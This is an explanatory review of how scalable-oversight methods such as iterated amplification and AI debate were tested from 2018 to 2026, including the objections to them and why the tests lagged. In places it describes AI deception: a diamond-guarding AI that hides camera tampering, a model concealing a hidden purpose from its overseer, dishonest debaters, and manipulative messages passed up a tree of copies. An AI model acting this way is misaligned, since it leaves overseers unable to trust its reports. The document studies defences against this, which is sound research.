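Accuracy rises with each layer, but the researchers chose the rule for combining the judges' opinions separately for each row, after seeing the results. For the bottom row, the rule was roughly that even the most sceptical judge had to give every step at least 23%. Accuracy on the same claims was 59% using the 25th percentile of the judges' estimates and a pass mark of 50%, and 55% using the median and a pass mark of 75%. Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. Ought said the results did not show a significant difference between one layer and two, the comparison that mattered most for amplification.

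The mistakes were more informative than the percentages. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The review called them "rich kids" and "brats", which sounds like teenagers, but the reviewer meant immature adults. The evidence for this was scattered throughout the review, so no 200-character quotation could show it. Some true claims failed for a similar reason, as when two paragraphs of description showed that a film was experimental but no single sentence did. Ought expected larger trees to help with such cases but ended these trials without testing that.

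### Summaries of whole books

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) came closest to the full loop of iterated amplification. It was an OpenAI project that used GPT-3, and Paul Christiano was one of its two managers. The novels it summarized averaged more than 100,000 words, but the model could read only 2,048 tokens (about 1,500 words) at a time.

A fixed rule cut each book into sections, and the model learned to summarise them. It then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until a single summary covered the book. Training at each level worked in the same way:

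1. The best current model writes the summaries that the task needs as input.
2. A person reads that input and either writes a good summary of it or compares two summaries by the model.
3. The model learns to imitate the person's summaries, then trains on the comparisons by RLHF.
4. The improved model writes new inputs, and the process repeats.

People could therefore judge a summary of a long stretch of a novel without having read it, with help from the model's earlier summaries. Judging full-book summaries directly would have cost more than 50 times as much per example. This design removed several simplifications that Christiano and colleagues had made in 2018 and left for later work to address. People replaced the algorithm, no formula could score the task, and the model learned from a reward as well as by imitation.

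For the main test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries of it from 1 to 7. The best model's summaries got a 6 more than 5% of the time and a 5 more than 15% of the time, but they often read like lists of events and were on average much worse than summaries written by people.

Errors built up from level to level, so ratings for whole books were lower than ratings for any single step. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, and the model, seeing only that passage, wrote that he asked for her hand in marriage. Raters checked each summary only against the text the model had been given, so a rater one level up could not have noticed the mistake and would have rewarded a summary that repeated it.

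More training at the higher levels did not help either. Models trained only on the first 10 to 13 sections of each book, and on one summary combining them, did about as well as models trained on the whole tree. The final version of the largest full-tree model was noticeably worse than the previous one. Wu and colleagues suspected that part of the problem was that each round changed the summaries the model received, so its input was always unlike its training data. Christiano and colleagues had worried about the same problem in 2018, but training on their toy tasks worked despite it.

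Wu and colleagues described their method as a form of iterated amplification in which a fixed rule splits the task, so the experiment did not test whether people can decide how to break up a problem. The team also left out the step in which a model learns to go straight from the question to the combined answer, here from a book to its summary, because GPT-3 could not read a whole book at once.

### Splitting questions with language models

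Ought had tried in 2019 to automate the splitting of questions with GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released that year. One system took questions such as which of the schools that Ernest Rutherford attended was founded most recently, broke them into subquestions, looked up each answer on Google and combined the results. It answered about 30% of the questions correctly. Another learned to break estimates, such as the number of cells in a frog, into simpler quantities, and its breakdowns matched the human ones 15% of the time. Most of Ought's trials used people because it judged that machine learning was not yet ready for open-ended reasoning.

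Stronger models changed this. In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues at Ought built programs that divide questions about scientific papers among many calls to a language model. To find out what placebo a medical trial used, for example, a program might find the most relevant section and then extract the answer from it. A developer compares the output with the known answer, inspects the record of calls to see where the program went wrong, and changes that part. If the program confused two experiments, the developer might make it list every experiment and ask about each separately.

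| Task | Simpler program | After refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the placebo in a medical trial | 25% | 65% |
| Evaluating whether participants kept to the treatment | 53% | 70% |
| Answering questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% |

These accuracies were measured on papers held out of the refinement, so the gains did not come only from fitting the programs to their examples. But Reppert and colleagues attribute most of the gains to better use of long texts, which the models of the time handled badly. Better reading is useful, but it is different from a group of copies reasoning beyond what one copy can do.

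In the paper's title, "iterated" refers to the developer repeatedly revising the program. Unlike in the 2018 loop, the model never trained on the results. The developer needed the right answers to tell which part had failed, so this method could not be used to find failures on questions whose answers nobody can check.

Reppert and colleagues also cite a finding by Press and colleagues that complicates any scheme of this kind. When a model answered all of a question's subquestions correctly, it still got the question itself wrong about 40% of the time. Asking and answering follow-up questions made these errors less common. A model can therefore answer every subquestion and still need help combining the answers, a task that amplification at first leaves to a person.

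### Models that train on their own answers

*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) includes the training that Ought's projects lacked, but does not split tasks into smaller ones. A model repeatedly trained on its own answers in a small language for transforming strings of text. An exact interpreter checked the answers, and no stronger model or person took part.

The researchers tested whether each round would make the next one more productive, or whether training would only make the model faster at finding answers it could already find. They let both the original and the trained model try each problem *K* times and counted a success if any attempt was right. The trained model was ahead when *K* was small, but with enough attempts the original model overtook it in every training run. Training had made correct answers more frequent but had not extended the range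 of problems the model could solve.

This experiment is only a limited warning about the repetition step, because it did not split tasks, which is how amplification is supposed to gain ability. It shows what can happen when repetition builds only on the model's own attempts.

Some recent work uses the vocabulary of the 2018 proposal but has little else in common with it. In *SAGE-32B* (2026), a "Distillation and Amplification" pipeline trains a model to use software tools, but the examples come from a larger model. Amplification was meant to train a system when no more capable teacher exists.

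| Project | Who splits the question | Does a model train on the combined answer? | Does the cycle repeat? | Are the questions open-ended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2018 | A short program, which a model learns to imitate | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ought, reading questions | People | No | No | No |
| Ought, film reviews | People | No | No | No |
| Wu and colleagues | A fixed rule | At each level, but never for a whole book | Yes | Yes |
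| Reppert and colleagues | Developers | No | By hand, without training | No |
| *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* | Nobody | No, on its own complete answers | Yes | No |

None of these projects ran the whole loop on open-ended questions, though somebody may have done so in unpublished or little-noticed work. The book-summary project had no learned or human-guided way of splitting the task and no model that answered the full question directly. Later models can read a whole novel at once.

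### Do well-meaning parts make a well-meaning whole?

The objections to amplification are older than most of the tests. In March 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that a system can go wrong even if every agent in it has good intentions. In his example, a roomful of good people operate a computer by hand, each following written rules for a few symbols. The program could be doing anything, and their goodness would make no difference because none of them would understand it.

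Yudkowsky asked whether a group of copies of one person could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that relies on calculus. Each copy starts out knowing only arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and stops work after that day, so none has time to learn calculus. If the group succeeds anyway, it may have followed a procedure that no member understands, and then no member can tell whether the result serves a good purpose.

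One of Ought's prototypes recorded what people did when they answered a question and reused those steps whenever the same situation came up. The engineer Derek Elkins evaluated two tiny expressions in a minimal programming language by hand. The recorded steps were then enough for the software to evaluate every other expression in that language, including ones whose evaluation never finishes. Small question-answering steps can therefore carry out any computation, and the person who supplied them need not know which computation they are performing.

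Christiano replied that the argument for amplification had never been that a system of aligned parts must be aligned. He thought a system turns harmful because something in it is optimising for the wrong thing. His plan was to start with weak agents that do not do this, combine them in a way that adds ability without adding such optimisation, and repeat. He agreed that the plan fails if the group ends up running a harmful optimiser, but thought the real disagreement was about how far thinking can be divided up. To resolve it, he suggested finding simple tasks on which the two of them expected different results and running the experiment.

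None of the projects above ran this test. They measured whether a group or model gave a right or good answer, not whether the whole had a goal that its members did not share. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, later described a measurable mechanism. In a large tree, a copy ignores its question and sends up a message saying that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. If the message is striking enough, each level passes it on. A very large tree would produce many such messages and select the most persuasive, even if every copy were honestly trying to help. An experimenter could run trees of different sizes and see whether more of these messages reach the top.

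Yudkowsky also questioned the step in which the model learns by imitation. A perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the person, he argued, but an AI able to produce one would have to be more capable than people in general, so it would already be dangerous before the method could begin. If the imitation is imperfect, nobody knows what else the model has picked up. Similarly, someone can easily check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube without being able to tell whether it also does something else.

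Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and that amplification would need help from other methods. One was an overseer that is smarter than the model and can see enough of its reasoning to notice a hidden purpose. Another was techniques for ruling out rare but disastrous behaviour. Christiano considered both hard unsolved problems, and said that proving either impossible would come close to proving the approach doomed.

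### Do hard problems come apart?

Wentworth's main objection, from 2022, was that companies are visibly bad at dividing up difficult thinking, despite having strong reasons to do it well. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows contract law, but together they usually produce a worse contract than an owner who also knows the law. If dividing knowledge between two willing people works this badly, there is little hope for a tree of thousands who each see a fragment of the problem. Amplification also needs nearly every part of a problem to split well, because a single part that doesn't can ruin the result.

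Wentworth thought Ought's relay experiment had shown exactly this. A participant said that the shared notes were mostly useless, and that in the end one person would ignore them and solve the problem alone. That account fits the messy notes in Goldhaber and Evans's report, but it makes the result sound clearer than it was. Players solved only four problems, and the researchers declined to draw a general conclusion.

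An engineer who had worked on many small design teams supported the objection with a more detailed example. Ten people can design a better device than one, but only by constantly explaining things to each other until they all understand much of the whole design. The best solution to a problem with a laser may be a different algorithm, and nobody will see that if no one understands both. Replacing the ten with a hundred people who each have a tenth of the time would ruin the project.

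In defence of the method, Wei Dai pointed out that economists attribute most of the inefficiency of organisations to their members' different interests, whereas copies of one person have the same interests. Wentworth answered that small start-ups whose members share a goal still struggle to coordinate. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, argued that the copies have other advantages, such as a shared way of thinking and time to practise a working method. Shah added that the method needs only a modest gain at each step, with a small group outperforming one person and a medium-sized group outperforming a small one. Wentworth conceded that a small team of copies of Wentworth would do much better than Wentworth alone, but expected no further gains from adding more copies.

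An experiment could settle the remaining disagreement, which is about scale. Researchers would need problems that no participant can solve within the time limit, and groups of increasing size with the same limit for each member. They would compare each group's results with those of one person given the same total time. If results kept improving as the groups grew, Wentworth would be wrong about those problems. Ought never made this comparison. Its trees took too long to finish, and its most successful trials had one or two layers.

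A negative result would be harder to interpret. Some defenders of the proposal never expected a few dozen people to solve a hard textbook exercise this way, because it relies on far larger trees and on software that reuses earlier work. Ought had chosen experiments that would support a safety argument if they succeeded but would not refute factored cognition if they failed. Language models make large trees affordable, so the cost of human labour no longer explains why the comparison is missing.

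### What a model knows but no subquestion reaches

Christiano came to worry about a different limit. A model might contain information that people cannot get out of it, however they divide the question. He called this inaccessible information in 2020. Suppose a model learns to predict what Alice will say next. People can check its predictions, and training improves them. To predict well, the model may also have learned a good deal about what Alice is thinking, but nobody can check its statements about her thoughts, so training does nothing to make them true.

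Amplification was meant to reach facts like these indirectly, by breaking the question into parts small enough to check. This works if the reason for believing the answer also breaks into such parts. But a model that has seen millions of conversations may recognise a pattern it could not justify step by step, just as the physicists in OpenAI's debates could be rightly confident of things they could not prove to a layperson. The tree of subquestions then gives a worse answer than the model could have given directly, and a company that insists on using the tree falls behind its competitors.

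This worry led to a new research programme. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, which published a report on "eliciting latent knowledge" that December. The report's central example is an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what the security cameras will show. A thief might tamper with the cameras so that the picture looks normal. The AI may know that the diamond is gone, and the problem is to train it to say so. This is hard because a model that describes what a person would conclude from the picture would earn the same reward on every case that people can check.

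Amplification builds an answer outside the model from steps a person can follow, while eliciting latent knowledge looks for a way to make the model honestly report what it has already worked out. The report considered an approach close to amplification, using AI assistants to help people understand more until they could see through the trick. But it objected that training might find ways of predicting the world faster than people could learn to understand them, even with help.

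The shift was not a sudden break with the earlier plan, which had always needed an overseer who could see into the model's reasoning. It also does not show that Ought's trials had refuted amplification. Wentworth recalls asking Christiano in 2019 what would happen if the trials failed, and Christiano answering that it would mean going back to more foundational research. Christiano was doing such research by 2022, but the argument about inaccessible information would have applied even if the trials had gone well.

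No experiment on existing models can show that a future model will have knowledge of this kind, because the report asked what could go wrong in the worst case. The milder claim, that decomposition already loses things a model knows, is easier to test. Ought's misread film review and the misunderstood request for a dance are small examples of evidence lost by cutting up a text, but a deeper tree or a longer excerpt might have recovered it. A better test would take a judgement that a model makes well by itself and that people cannot make, hide the true answer, and measure how much accuracy remains when copies of the model work through subquestions instead. Reppert and colleagues compared answers produced with more and less decomposition, but on tasks where the model did badly without help, so it had little knowledge to lose.

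## Why the tests came late: people, priorities and the models available

Some of the tests that the 2018 papers called for needed only people, so researchers could have started them at once. Others needed language models that could argue about a long text, and those models arrived in early 2023. Each gap in this table starts on the date when the test became possible, so missing technology does not explain the long gaps.

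| What the 2018 papers asked for | What it needed | Possible from | First run | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal debates about a photograph, with one pixel revealed | People only | 2018 | Informal games at OpenAI in 2018; apparently no formal run | 8 years, still open |
| Value judgements by biased human judges | People only | 2018 | Disputed facts in 2025; moral questions before human judges apparently never | 7 years for the facts |
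| Expert debaters before a lay judge | People only | 2018 | OpenAI's physics trials in 2019; controlled comparisons in 2022 | 1 year; 4 years |
| Amplification with a person in place of the algorithm | People only | 2018 | Ought in 2018, without training a model | Months |
| Theory with more realistic judges and debaters | Mathematicians | 2018 | Judges who hear few arguments in 2019; debaters with limited computing power in 2023 | 1 year; 5 years |
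| Machine games that imitate a human judge's limits | Small neural networks | 2018 | The digit game in 2018 | None |
| Amplification on tasks that no formula can score | A language model and paid raters | 2020 | Book summaries in 2021 | 1 year |
| AIs debating in words before human judges | Models that can argue about a long text | Early 2023 | Michael and colleagues in 2023 | Months |
| Training on the verdicts of such debates | The same models | Early 2023 | Anthropic in 2023; with a fixed judge in 2024 | Months; 1 year |
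| The full amplification loop on messy real tasks | A model that can imitate the person who splits the question | Around 2023 | Apparently never | 3 years, still open |
| Debate combined with other safety methods | A model trained by debate | 2023 | Only on paper, in a 2025 safety case sketch | 3 years, still open |

When a test needed better models, researchers usually ran it within about a year of getting them. The longest delays were mostly for tests that needed only people. Ought and OpenAI soon started experiments with people, but those were exploratory trials.

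Some of the dates are estimates. In a December 2023 talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman said that nine months earlier the best models could only just begin to debate questions about QuALITY's long stories. Bowman worked with the groups at New York University and Anthropic that ran some of the first such debates. The date for the full amplification loop is a rougher estimate, because Christiano and colleagues thought in 2018 that imitating the person might take a high-quality language model but did not say how good it would have to be.

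It is also hard to show that nobody ran a test. The short history of debate experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* starts with the reading studies of 2022 and contains no pixel debates. But it leaves out OpenAI's physics trials, so a small pixel study could be missing too.

### The pixel game and the biased judge

OpenAI had everything the pixel game required: a website, plenty of photographs and staff who had played it. But Irving and colleagues left the formal version to future work. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, by Irving and Askell, explains their hesitation. A judge could expose the liar by giving both players 15 seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible, but this works only because people are slow at making up lies, which may not be true of an AI. They did not want to run a full version without a more careful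 design that drew on existing social science.

Even a successful test would have proved little. Irving and colleagues had pointed out that someone could accept that debate works for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it works for hard moral questions.

Another request was to find out whether debate works when the judge is biased. The 2018 paper suggested choosing a subject on which people's unaided answers are prone to bias, then seeing how the bias changes as the debate gets longer. In 2019, Irving and Askell proposed a concrete version based on a study by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who had sent employers about 5,000 résumés, giving otherwise identical ones either white-sounding or African American-sounding names. The name changed how often employers responded. Irving and Askell's version would add a few steps of debate before the decision, because an argument that relied on the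 applicant's name might look openly racist even to a judge who would otherwise have discriminated without noticing.

The experimenter would not need to know whether a particular applicant deserves an interview, because most people agree that the answer should not depend on the name. The main weakness is that participants, unlike the employers in the original study, would know they were in an experiment.

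Irving and Askell also considered choices between gambles, where psychologists have documented many biases. One example was a choice between $2 for certain and a gamble with a 40% chance of $1 and a 60% chance of $3. An honest debater might settle the question by calculating that the gamble is worth $2.20 on average, leaving the dishonest debater little to say.

Neither experiment seems to have been run, although both needed only people. In June 2025, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues wrote in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* that nobody had systematically studied whether debate can lead people with opposing beliefs towards more accurate judgements. A month later, *Confirmation bias* described research on such biases in scalable oversight as rare.

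Rahman and colleagues filled part of the gap. They screened 650 people and chose 68, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, before and after questioning either two debaters or a single consultant. The debaters and consultants were all copies of GPT-4o and could cite reference sources.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
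|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate helped both groups by about seven points. Its advantage over consultancy came mostly from the mainstream judges, whom consultants often talked out of correct answers. Among the sceptics, debate's 4.7-point lead over consultancy was not significant (p = 0.2). The study's evidence for debate over consultancy is therefore weakest for people whose general beliefs were wrong, who were the main concern of the 2018 request.

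The claims about COVID-19 also had answers that scientists could check, unlike moral questions. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) came closer to the original request by using subjective questions, and cited the 2018 paper as having called for this. Its judges were personas designed to disagree with the debater, so it did not test human bias. Because these questions had no right answers, the researchers studied the debaters' own beliefs instead. They found that AI debaters were more persuasive when arguing for what they believed, but this does not show whether a biased person would reach a better moral judgement.

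### What human experiments cost

Irving and Askell admitted that expert debaters might be hard or expensive to find, but thought money could solve this because machine learning was a well-funded field. Experiments with people also take a lot of time. Each debate in the New York University study took about two hours, and Bowman recalled students coming in for several hours a week over several months.

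Even so, the study was too small. Suppose debate really does beat consultancy by ten points, at 84% against 74%, as Michael and colleagues found. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance threshold, an experimenter needs this many sessions of each kind:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.84\times 0.16+0.74\times 0.26)}{0.10^2} \approx 256$$

The first bracket combines the significance threshold with the desired chance of detection, and the second measures how much the two accuracies vary by luck. With its 154 debates and 96 consultancies, the study had slightly less than a 50% chance of finding a significant difference if the ten-point advantage was real. Running 256 debates would have taken more than 500 hours, not counting the consultancies.

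That is a few months of full-time work, which a company like OpenAI could have paid for in 2019. Organising it was harder, because the debaters had to lie well, know the subject, practise and keep coming back.

Language models removed most of this work. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, an average session took the participant about 11 minutes, so 448 debates took roughly 80 hours of judging. Part of the saving came from easier material, since their claims were a single sentence long and the New York University stories took half an hour to read. But better models clearly made experiments with human judges less time-consuming, and they also made experiments without people possible. Human testing was therefore delayed partly by the models available, even though better ones were not strictly necessary.

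Researchers also moved away from human judges because models were cheap. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) analyses 507 human decisions and more than 75,000 by models. Whether models can replace human judges is disputed. In 2025, Rahman and colleagues found that AI judges imitating their human participants were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the participants. In the 2026 study, debate helped the people but not most of the model judges. The AI judges in the 2025 study may have scored well because they had learned the facts about COVID-19 in training.

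The same contrast appeared with groups of judges. In 2018, Irving and colleagues suggested a majority vote among several judges as a possible remedy for bias. In the 2026 study, voting helped people but did not significantly help groups of three to seven models. When copies of one model deliberated, minority judges with the right answer abandoned it more often than mistaken minority judges adopted it. The pattern reversed when the group contained different models. The researchers wrote that experiments with several judges were still rare.

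### A handful of people

Few people worked on debate at first. Irving and colleagues thanked three people for informally playing the human-only versions. In February 2019, OpenAI wrote in its post about *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that it was just starting its research with human participants and wanted to hire social scientists full time. Askell had made the same appeal in a London talk in 2018, arguing that teaching an AI what people want might take millions or tens of millions of short human judgements, so better judges would be very valuable.

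Irving and Askell wanted social scientists to find out how well people judge debates by default, whether training improves them, and whether people who judge well on one subject also judge well on others. They hoped for "superjudges", like the superforecasters that psychologist Philip Tetlock had identified, amateurs who predict world events better than many professionals. Skilled judges would matter most on questions whose answers nobody can check. In 2023, Bowman still called it a big open question whether judges trained on checkable subjects would do well on much harder and less familiar ones.

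The informal debates that Irving and Askell ran in the meantime show why they wanted help. In one, two people who knew theoretical computer science argued about whether two classes of problems are probably equal. The judge, a layperson, sat with them while they wrote the transcript but had little chance to speak. The judge picked the liar because of a simple misunderstanding of the question, which the honest debater never noticed. Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions in the next debate, but the reading experiments of 2022 still did not allow this.

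By the time Filan interviewed Barnes in April 2021, the group had broken up. Barnes was still at OpenAI but no longer worked on debate, and Christiano was starting a new research organisation. By 2022 Irving was at DeepMind. Barnes said "experiments" was a slightly strong word for the earlier work, which had been more like "fiddling around" with the rules.

Losing staff may not have been what ended the trials. Barnes said that changes to the rules had fixed several problems but could not fix obfuscated arguments, which needed "a completely different approach". Christiano was already working on one, known as imitative generalisation. Barnes did not give this as the reason for leaving debate, but the account suggests that the researchers moved on at least partly because they had reached the limit of what rule changes could fix. More staff might have found that limit sooner or measured how often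 it mattered in practice, but would not have removed it.

Many more people were working on debate by the mid-2020s. The 2018 debate paper had three authors, all at OpenAI. The study by Rahman and colleagues had 14 authors from eight institutions, including Julian Michael, and the 2026 study of prior beliefs had 17, many of them in Argentina. Author lists are a crude measure, since some listed authors do little and some contributors are left out, but they do show that human experiments on debate no longer depended on a few people at one company.

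### Simpler methods came first

Irving told the Future of Life Institute in *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019) that OpenAI's safety work had three parts. The first was methods for learning from human feedback, such as ways to learn from few examples and cope with poor data. The second was how people respond to the questions they are asked. The third was how to supervise systems stronger than people, and debate was one technique for that.

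Debate training, like RLHF, relies on a model that has learned to predict human verdicts, so that method had to work before anyone could train a model by debate. In 2021 Barnes compared debate training to OpenAI's project on summarising text, which used RLHF. Christiano, a co-author of both 2018 proposals, led that project, so he was spending time on a simpler kind of training in which the human judge had no help. OpenAI's book-summary project soon added that help.

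*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed taking models that already contained more knowledge about a task, such as giving health advice, than some people have, and finding ways to make them use it. Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, but was writing in a personal capacity. Cotra guessed that this kind of work would have taken about another year to appear at the same scale and quality if Christiano had not led the summarising project.

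Cotra also suggested a test called sandwiching, which uses a model whose ability at a task falls between that of experts and a less able group of people. Researchers give the less able group tools, possibly including AI assistants, and see whether it can supervise the model as well as the experts could. The experts take no part in training and only measure success. Researchers can therefore test oversight without waiting for a model that is better than every human. Bowman and colleagues took up the design in their 2022 paper.

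Several obstacles to this work were unrelated to its merit. Cotra guessed that AI alignment research received tens of millions of dollars a year, compared with tens of billions for AI as a whole. People worried about long-term risks had put less time and money into this work than into abstract theory, experiments in simple game worlds and conventional research on making models reliable. Only a few organisations offered jobs in the area, and the models were mostly available only inside companies. Open Philanthropy was unsure whether to make the area a priority and was not seeking grant applications for it. These are one person's estimates, but Cotra made them at the time, without hindsight.

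Ought had also turned from asking whether a group of limited thinkers can answer any question to making a product that helps researchers. Its trials with teams of people had stopped by the time someone from the organisation replied to Cotra's post, saying that Ought was already doing such work by building Elicit, a research assistant based on GPT-3.

Cotra also considered the objection that researchers should test a specific long-term solution, such as Christiano's. She thought projects might shed light on such ideas, but that it would be a mistake to organise the whole field around one because the theory was still changing too much. If others agreed, uncertainty about the proposals was a reason to give testing them a lower priority.

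### When the models could argue

In 2018, Irving and colleagues wrote that systems for open conversation were far from human performance, and that it was hard even to measure how good they were. In February 2019, Irving and Askell wrote that real debates in natural language were "well beyond" the systems of the day. Both statements date from the period, so they are good evidence of why the researchers used images and people.

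By March 2019 Irving was a little more hopeful. Besides using people as debaters, researchers could try very short debates on existing question-answering datasets. One model would answer a question and another would make a single objection, perhaps just by pointing to the wrong word or phrase. Irving thought this could, at least in theory, work better than answering directly on some tasks, and he hoped to lengthen the debates as models improved.

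The hope was probably premature. Ought's attempts that year to split questions with GPT-2 mostly failed, and Anthropic's 2023 debates still left out the objection Irving had wanted.

In 2021, Cotra wrote that until about 2019 there were no models that could outperform people on tasks without a clear score, and that researchers had formed their agendas before such work was an option. Even after GPT-3 came out in 2020, Cotra thought models might still be too weak to take part in debates or give human judges useful help, but expected this to become possible within a couple of years. Bowman's date of early 2023 fits this forecast.

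Barnes told Filan in 2021 that one could take a model like GPT-3, which already knew a lot about the world, and train it further to debate. So the method was known two years before models could carry it out well. A lab could have tried it sooner and documented the failure, which would have shown how much models still had to improve. OpenAI's book summaries provided similar evidence about amplification, because even poor summaries showed how errors build up.

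Bowman said that when the New York University work started, the researchers used people as debaters because language models "weren't quite reliable enough to be interesting". This account dates from less than a year later, and the study's disappointing GPT-4 debates support it.

Researchers then needed better test questions. In QuALITY, debaters quote from a story, so in a long enough debate the judge ends up reading all of it. To avoid this, David Rein and others at New York University wrote GPQA, a set of biology, chemistry and physics questions. People with advanced training in the right field can answer them, but experts in other fields do badly even after searching the web for half an hour or more. GPT-4 with a search tool scored 39%, and Bowman said in December 2023 that current models were not good enough to debate the questions.

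By 2026 researchers had the opposite problem. Most of the mathematics problems in the MATS project, for example, were too easy for the model being trained. Debate training needs questions with known answers that are too hard for the judge and that the debater sometimes gets wrong. As models improve, fewer questions meet all three conditions, so any set of questions is useful only for a limited time. Work on debate that started in 2023 or 2024 could use existing datasets, while later work increasingly has to pay for new ones.

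### The part that better models did not unlock

The version of debate that became testable in 2023 was also less ambitious than the original. In Bowman's version, a judge should settle on an answer only after seeing a fully satisfactory argument for it. If one debater argues much better but leaves questions open, the judge should stay at 50% confidence. Bowman accepted that many debates would end without a verdict, as long as the verdicts judges did give were right.

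A high standard of proof protects the judge, and so does an opponent who points out what the argument leaves out. Bowman acknowledged that the standard makes the opponent partly redundant, but wanted both because relying on the standard alone would mean trusting human reasoning to be nearly infallible.

But the method fails whenever the simplest argument for the right answer is too complicated for any human judge. Bowman said that the 2018 proposal was meant to handle those cases, but that theorists still had open problems to solve before anyone could put that part into practice. Models that could argue well were enough to test whether two opponents help a judge find the truth in a story, but not whether a judge can trust one path through an argument that nobody can read in full. Prover-estimator debate, which theorists designed for that problem, appeared only in 2025.

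Bowman also worried that human judges might keep making mistakes on some topics or kinds of argument however often someone corrected them, and that enough of these blind spots could undermine the whole method. Bowman thought there was little evidence either way because the question fell between established scientific fields. Irving and Askell had asked social scientists to study it almost five years earlier.
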